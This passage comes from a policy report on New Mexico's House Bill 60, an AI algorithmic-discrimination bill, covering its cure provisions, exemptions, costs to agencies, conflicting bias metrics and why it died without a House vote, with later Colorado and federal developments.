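4. The deployer depends on the developer's documentation to resolve the violation and has met the impact assessment's requirements on discrimination risks.
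5. The company proves that it made an honest mistake, that the mistake touched fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered it.

A developer probably could never have met all five conditions. Suppose a vendor releases an update to its tenant-screening software on June 1, 2027 and accidentally sends customers the wrong documentation. An internal review catches the error on June 4, and the vendor corrects and reports it the next day. The vendor meets the second condition, but only because it found the error so quickly. The seven days run from the violation, not from its discovery, so a vendor that found the error on June 9 would have missed the deadline.

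The vendor must then prove that reasonable diligence could not have found an error that its own review had just found, which it could do only if that review was unusually thorough. The fourth condition is even harder to meet because it describes a deployer's situation, and on the most natural reading, a developer can't meet it at all. On a looser reading, the vendor could rely on a customer that needed the corrected documents, but only if that customer had done its own impact assessment properly.

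A deployer could meet the fourth condition more easily, but it would have to get the documents from its vendor and cure the violation within the same seven days. Bedeaux also read the five conditions as applying together. Alternatives would have made more sense, but the text joins the conditions with "and".

The substitute added a 90-day right to cure that was just as hard to use. Until the State Department of Justice issued rules, it would have had to send a company a notice describing the violation and how to cure it, then wait 90 days before suing. But the same section let the department enforce the act only after it had issued rules, so the right to notice applied only while the department could not sue under the act.

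The notice might have had some effect in two ways, though the text does not make clear whether either would have been allowed. The department might have sued earlier under the Unfair Practices Act, since the waiting period covered only the new act's enforcement powers. Or it might have sent a notice on November 1, 2026, issued its rules on January 1, 2027, and sued on January 31 if the company had not cured the violation.

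### Small firms and banks

Richards warned that the bill would be especially hard on small businesses. He cited the Chamber's own finding that 98% of them use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled". That figure shows how common AI is, but it is weak evidence of the bill's effect on them, because the bill placed most of its duties on tools that influence consequential decisions. His argument about compliance costs is stronger, because a small landlord has no legal department to write a risk policy.

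The committee's main change probably made this problem worse. The introduced bill let deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees skip impact assessments if they met other conditions. The substitute replaced the employee limit with a limit of fewer than 50 affected consumers. A property manager with 12 employees and 300 applicants a year would have lost the exemption, while a company with 500 employees that used AI to screen 40 job applicants could have gained it.

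Counting consumers makes sense if the aim is to limit harm, since a tiny company can screen thousands of people. But the committee set no time period for the count. If the count were cumulative, a landlord with 20 applicants a year would exceed the limit in the third year.

Some smaller changes would have let deployers reuse a developer's documents in their impact assessments and state where they depended on information they did not control. Deployers would also have had until 120 days after the rules came out to check their systems for discrimination. If the rules had come out on January 1, 2027, the deadline would have moved from March 1 to May 1.

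The substitute, however, would have required developers to disclose more. The introduced bill called for documents such as "model cards" and "dataset cards", which are standard summaries of a model or its data, but did not define the terms. The substitute instead required information on "all model input data and training data", along with the data's demographic make-up, known limitations and potential biases. The Electronic Transactions Association had warned that even general disclosures could help criminals evade fraud detection. The introduced bill already let developers withhold trade secrets and information that would create a security risk to them, and the committee gave deployers the same protection.

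In *Agency Bill Analysis*, a review for the state's Economic Development Department, Sackett (2025) warned that companies might stop offering AI services in New Mexico or choose not to locate there. The first risk is more plausible than the second, because a developer in Texas that sold hiring software to New Mexico employers would have had the same duties as one in Albuquerque. Moving away would not have helped a developer unless it also gave up its New Mexico customers. Sackett did not estimate how many companies might leave.

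Richards also objected to a "patchwork" of state laws. The introduced bill limited this problem by copying much of Colorado's act, but the committee's new definition of AI, consumer-based exemption and five-part defense all made the bill less like that act. A company operating in both states would have had more differences to track, even where the new wording favored it.

The Electronic Transactions Association asked the legislature to add Colorado's exemption for banks and credit unions whose regulators examine them under guidance on high-risk AI. The introduced bill already had a stricter version, which the association did not mention. It applied only if the regulators' rules were at least substantially equivalent to New Mexico's. The committee extended the exemption to banks' service providers, but it also required the regulators' rules to make banks tell consumers about the AI system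 and its role in the decision. A federal rule that only required lenders to explain why they had refused a loan would not have qualified them for the exemption.

The right to appeal drew opposite complaints. The Electronic Transactions Association said human review was impractical for payments companies, because people can't replace software in tasks such as calculating a credit score. Curry and Thackaberry reported that the Health Care Authority's lawyers wanted the bill to "require" human review rather than "allow" it. The committee left the wording unchanged, so appeals had to allow for human review only if technically feasible.

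### Public bodies

Clack wanted the legislature to exempt state agencies. Without new funding, he argued, the bill could stop them from adopting AI that helps residents with licenses and benefits. Under his department's proposal, the department and the state's Office of Cybersecurity would approve each agency's AI plans in advance and review the systems every year. This would have been stricter than House Bill 60 in one respect, since the bill did not require approval before an agency used AI. But the proposal would have removed the public's rights to notices, reasons and appeals when a state agency made the decision.

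The committee instead named public entities in the definition of a deployer. Hilla described the resulting cost to agencies as "indeterminate but substantial" from the 2027 fiscal year. The courts had estimated needing $400,000 for staff under the introduced bill, and she expected costs to rise under the substitute. Part of this increase may have come from clearer wording rather than new duties, since several agencies had already read the introduced bill as covering them.

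Hilla said the bill might affect the Health Care Authority, which planned to add AI to its Medicaid system in a way that the substitute would cover, and some school districts, which already used AI to track absences. Tracking absences alone would probably not count as a consequential decision. She also found it unclear whether the Department of Information Technology would have to report discrimination in systems it oversees but does not run, and how the state would penalize its own agencies. Local governments would have had the same duties, often without the staff or expertise to carry them out.

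The bill would also have given the State Department of Justice the work of writing and enforcing rules. Mendez (2025), in *Agency Bill Analysis*, a staff review for the department, noted that the bill provided no money for this. But the department would have had time to request funding before the act took effect, so this was a cost for the legislature to plan for rather than a flaw in the bill's design.

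Mendez also found two drafting problems. The introduced bill let companies label documents as "proprietary information", a category that the state's public records law does not protect. The committee deleted that phrase but did not fix the second problem, a provision saying that nothing in the act restricts compliance with municipal laws. Mendez warned that this provision might let a city change how the act applied within its borders.

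### How to measure discrimination

In *Agency Bill Analysis*, a review for the Higher Education Department, Leakakos (2025) called "reasonable care" imprecise and doubted that residents would know when an AI system had discriminated against them. Even an investigation might not explain why a black-box system had discriminated. Courts apply standards of reasonable care in many other areas, so the phrase alone is not a serious defect, but deciding what a careful company should measure is a harder problem.

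Sandia National Laboratories raised this problem in comments that Hilla summarized. It said that there were no best practices yet for detecting and reducing bias, and that the metrics were inconsistent and sometimes in conflict. To see how they can conflict, suppose tenant-screening software scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and we somehow know who would pay the rent reliably:

| | Group A | Group B |
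|---|---|---|
| Would pay reliably | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would pay reliably | 48 | 24 |
| Share of approved applicants who would pay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable payers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 30% |

The software treats the groups equally by two measures. An approved applicant is equally likely to pay in either group, and a reliable payer is equally likely to be approved. But members of Group B are only half as likely to be approved overall.

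The landlord can't fix this without giving up some equality elsewhere. If it approves 60 people from Group B, at most 30 of them will pay reliably, so the share of that group's approved applicants who pay falls from 80% to 50% or less. If it instead approves only 30 people from Group A, at most half of that group's 60 reliable payers can get an apartment, compared with 80% in Group B.

A rejected applicant from Group B would cite the approval rates, while the landlord would cite the other two measures. The bill did not specify which measure to use, and it did not prohibit any particular gap. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination depended on whether a difference was "unlawful" under existing law. This definition leaves courts some flexibility but gives little guidance to a company that has to check that its software "is not causing algorithmic discrimination".

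Sandia suggested that the bill focus on transparency and hold the person using AI responsible for the decision. The conflict between metrics supports the focus on transparency, because a company that discloses several metrics lets others see the trade-off. It is a weaker reason to hold only the user responsible, since the vendor often knows far more than the user about how the software performs for different groups.

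Both versions of the bill required developers to disclose which bias metrics they had used and how they had measured them, but neither required any particular metric. The committee's only addition was to require the State Department of Justice to consult AI experts, civil rights groups, companies, unions and others before writing the rules. The department could have used those rules to tell companies what to measure, but it might not have done so until January 2027.

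## Why the bill never reached a vote, and what followed

House Bill 60 passed both its committees, then sat on the House calendar for more than three weeks without a vote. The calendars and roll calls suggest that the leaders of the Democratic majority gave other bills priority, but the leaders don't appear to have explained why. Chandler blamed "Big Tech". Lobbying, cost and doubts among Democrats all remain possible reasons.

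### From filing to the House calendar

Chandler filed the bill on January 9, 2025, twelve days before the session opened. The Consumer and Public Affairs Committee passed it 4–1 on January 30, the same day the four business groups wrote to the committee's chair. All four Democrats on the committee voted yes, and John Block, a Republican, voted no (New Mexico Legislature, 2025).

The Judiciary Committee, with Chandler as chair and her co-sponsor Romero as vice chair, passed its substitute 8–3 on February 24. The yes votes included Javier Martínez, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Alan Martinez, a Republican (New Mexico Legislature, 2025; New Mexico House of Representatives, *House Standing Committees*, 2025). The committee's other three Republicans voted no.

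Two more Democratic leaders, Reena Szczepanski and Dayan Hochman-Vigil, voted yes. The Albuquerque Journal's *NM House Democrats, Republicans elect new leadership teams for upcoming 60-day session* identifies Szczepanski as majority floor leader, and the New Mexico House Democratic Campaign Committee's *Our Leadership* lists Hochman-Vigil as majority whip.

On February 26 the bill was on the temporary calendar, where most bills wait one day before they can go to the floor, according to the New Mexico House of Representatives' *Daily Calendar* (2025). The next day it was 36th on the *Daily Calendar*'s list for third reading, the stage at which the House debates a bill and takes its final vote. A headline on the Transparency Coalition's page *In the News* (2025) described the bill as "moving to a floor vote in the House". The bill had risen to 9th by March 17 and was 8th of 44 on March 22,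 the last day of the session.

### What "postponed indefinitely" meant

The bill was on the House calendar until March 22, so the House can't have killed it in February. But the tracking website FastDemocracy dates the bill's end to February 25, with the entry "Action Postponed Indefinitely", and Ungovr's *New Mexico* (2026), a summary of state AI law, also says that it died in February.

The phrase comes from a routine motion at the end of the session. *Final Passage (Not on Table)*, the New Mexico House of Representatives' script for floor motions, has the majority floor leader move to postpone action indefinitely on almost every bill still on the calendar, on the Speaker's table or in committee. The House then adjourns for the year. If the House followed this script in 2025, Szczepanski made the motion that ended House Bill 60 and almost every other unfinished bill, even though she had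 voted for House Bill 60 in committee.

FastDemocracy seems to give this entry the date of a bill's last recorded action, which for House Bill 60 was the Judiciary Committee's report. Another tracker, Open States (2025), dates the same entry for a different bill to June 3, more than two months after the legislature adjourned. BillTrack50 (2025) is more helpful because it lists separate dates for House Bill 60's last action (February 25) and its death (March 22).

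### Chandler's explanation

At an AI summit in Albuquerque on December 1, 2025, Chandler called House Bill 60 "a big algorithm bill" and said "the forces were out and about" to kill it, according to KANW's *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation* (2025). She later added that by "the forces" she meant "Big Tech".

As the lead sponsor, Chandler was well placed to know who had worked against her bill, but she named no company and no lawmaker who had changed sides. No lobbying disclosure or news report from March 2025 appears to connect a particular company to the bill's failure to reach a vote. The documented opposition comes from the trade groups' letters, and both committees passed the bill despite them. If lobbying did stop the bill, it probably did so in March, through private conversations with House leaders or other members.

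Chandler's 2024 bill on AI transparency suggests that a bill could stall without such a campaign. House Bill 184 dealt with the government's own use of AI, so most private companies had little reason to fight it. According to LegiScan's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence Transparency* (2024), it cleared one House committee on January 29 and the Judiciary Committee on February 3, then died without a floor vote. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 session lasted only 30 days, which left less time for every bill.

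### Floor time and who controlled it

Many other bills ran out of time in 2025. On the morning of March 22, 30 House bills were still waiting for a vote, according to the *Daily Calendar*. They also needed to pass the Senate, so they had almost no chance of becoming law. The Speaker had co-sponsored one of them, a bill to protect reporters from spying, and two others were Chandler's. Eight had passed both of their committees unanimously, including a bill on a state mineral that was one place ahead of House Bill 60. A bill's failure to reach a vote was therefore weak evidence that anyone powerful opposed it.

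But the House didn't take bills in order. Several measures that were far behind House Bill 60 on the *Daily Calendar* for March 17 overtook it that week:

| Measure | Place on March 17 | Result by March 22 |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 60 | 9th | No vote |
| House Bill 493, on accountability in public finance | 52nd | Passed the House and returned from the Senate with amendments |
| House Joint Memorial 9, on an interim committee for AI | 69th | Passed the House 63–0 |
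| House Memorial 2, on a working group for AI in education | 72nd | Passed the House 63–0 |

The best comparison is House Bill 493, which passed both chambers in five days. The House therefore had time, even on March 17, to advance a bill its leaders wanted.

The Speaker did not have sole control over the order in which the House took up bills. Under the 2021 edition of the New Mexico House's *House Rules*, the chief clerk presents bills in calendar order "unless otherwise directed by the house", and the House settles questions of priority by vote, without debate. But the Speaker presides, and his party had a 44–26 majority in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *2025 New Mexico legislative session*. If he and the floor leader had wanted a vote on House Bill 60, they could almost certainly have arranged one.

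One possible reason for holding the bill back was the time needed to debate it. The House's script includes a motion to close debate after three hours of consideration. On March 11 the House passed 15 bills in one long session, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *House Passes 15 Bills In Productive Day*. Three hours on House Bill 60 could have kept several other bills from reaching a vote.

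The two AI memorials were much easier to pass because they only called for study. LegiScan's *Lesc Artificial Intelligence Work Group* (2025) shows that House Memorial 2 passed on March 19 with no opposing votes. House Joint Memorial 9 passed the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Interim Committee* (2025), with support from all four Republicans who had voted against House Bill 60 in committee. It reached the Senate on March 20, two days before adjournment, and died there. These votes show that lawmakers in both parties were willing to study AI, but they are weak evidence of how many would have voted to regulate it.

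The House found time for at least some divisive bills. Chandler's bill on paid family and medical leave, which had passed its last committee by only 6–5, was 15th on the *Daily Calendar* for February 28. It was off the calendar by March 3, presumably because the House had taken it up. Chandler could evidently get a controversial bill to the floor, so House Bill 60 may have mattered less to her colleagues, or even to her.

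### Cost and doubts among Democrats

The bill's expected cost rose during the session. In January Hilla called the attorney general's added cost "indeterminate but minimal", but in her review of the substitute she warned of substantial costs to state agencies. The New Mexico House of Representatives' *House Rules* require the Speaker to send any bill that requires public spending to the Appropriations and Finance Committee before third reading, but House Bill 60 went straight from the Judiciary Committee to the calendar. Cost may have made some members reluctant, but it did not formally block the bill.

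Doubts among Democrats are harder to rule out. With all 70 members voting, the bill would have needed 36 votes, so it could have lost eight Democrats and still passed without Republican votes. All ten Democrats who voted on it in committee supported it, but the other 34 never had to take a position. Some of the ten may also have had doubts, since members sometimes vote to move a colleague's bill out of committee without wanting it to become law.

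Democratic Senator William Soules expressed the clearest doubts at a committee meeting in July 2025, four months after the session. According to KUNM, he questioned whether the state should regulate AI or leave it to the federal government. He suggested funding an agency that could adapt its rules instead of passing "a super long technical bill" that would soon be out of date. Soules had no vote in the House, but if House leaders had heard similar views from senators in March, they would have had a reason not to spend hours on a bill that might fail in the Senate.

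Attorney General Raúl Torrez had his own AI bill, House Bill 401, which would have set penalties for people who used AI-generated material to harass, extort or defame others. It never left its House committee. Torrez cited House Bill 401 when he spoke about the need for state AI laws in May 2025, according to Route Fifty's *New Mexico AG opposes U.S. House GOP efforts to restrict state laws*. His office would have enforced House Bill 60, so his strong support might have helped it get a vote.

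### What happened in Virginia and Colorado

Virginia came closer than New Mexico to enacting a similar law. Its legislature passed House Bill 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025. New Mexico's session had ended two days earlier, so the veto can't explain why House Bill 60 never reached a vote. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the Virginia bill's sponsor, joined Chandler at the December summit. She said that her "comprehensive" efforts had failed because lawmakers' understanding of AI and comfort with it varied too much, KANW reported. At the same event, Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures said that states were turning to narrower measures. Ten states had passed laws on AI in health care in 2025.

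Colorado passed an AI law but never put it into effect. The legislature postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that the state's attorney general also agreed not to enforce the law that summer while a replacement was pending.

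On May 14 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 act would never take effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the mandatory risk management programs and yearly impact assessments, according to an analysis on Mondaq (2026).

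| | House Bill 60 and Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Disclosures and rights for consumers | Yes | Yes |

The remaining duties apply when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A rental applicant in Denver would keep some rights to information, but her landlord would not have to assess its screening software for bias every year. But the new law strengthens one protection against discrimination. According to the Mondaq analysis, it voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology, so a software vendor could not make the landlord pay for the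 vendor's own discrimination.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. If New Mexico had enacted House Bill 60, its duties would have begun on July 1, 2026, just as the 2024 Colorado law it was based on disappeared. This timing gives some support to the business groups' complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Colorado never tried the 2024 approach, so whether it would have reduced discrimination is unknown.

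### Federal efforts to limit state laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a federal budget bill. Torrez joined other attorneys general from across the country in opposing it. Senate Republicans shortened the ban to five years and added exceptions, but the final law did not include it, KUNM reported.

By the December summit, President Donald Trump had drafted an executive order to punish states that passed their own AI rules, according to KANW. Chandler said she had heard that AI companies were still pressing him to stop states from doing so. Lowenstein Sandler later reported that an executive order challenging state AI laws had complicated matters for companies in Colorado. These efforts came after House Bill 60 had died, but they made it riskier for New Mexico to try again.

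### The 2026 bill and plans for 2027

Chandler said at the summit that she would bring back a pared-down version of House Bill 60 focused on transparency, including making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. On January 5, 2026, she filed House Bill 28, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which Ungovr describes as a bill on the transparency of consequential decisions. The new bill therefore seems to have kept some of House Bill 60's disclosures and, judging by Chandler's comments, dropped the broader duties on discrimination.

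The bill did not advance. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) marks it "Not Printed" on January 21 and shows no committee hearing. It probably stalled because the legislature meets for 30 days in even-numbered years and deals mainly with the budget and subjects that the governor adds to the agenda. The New Mexico Legislature's *Action Abbreviations* calls bills that qualify "germane".

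KSFR's *As worldwide crackdown on Grok chatbot continues* (2026) reported that Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham did not make AI regulation a priority that year and had not ruled another of Chandler's bills, House Bill 22, germane. House Bill 22 would have let victims of sexualized deepfakes sue the people who made them, and it never got a committee hearing either. House Bill 28 probably died for the same reason.

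Chandler told KSFR that she would introduce legislation in 2027 on "a whole litany of AI issues". Most members of the interim science and technology committee had also committed to working on a plan for that year's session, according to KUNM. The session will last 60 days, as did the one in which House Bill 60 died. Sessions of that length have no limits on subject, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Latest from the New Mexico Legislature* (2026). The governor will not be able to keep an AI bill off the agenda, but House leaders will still influence which bills get a vote.
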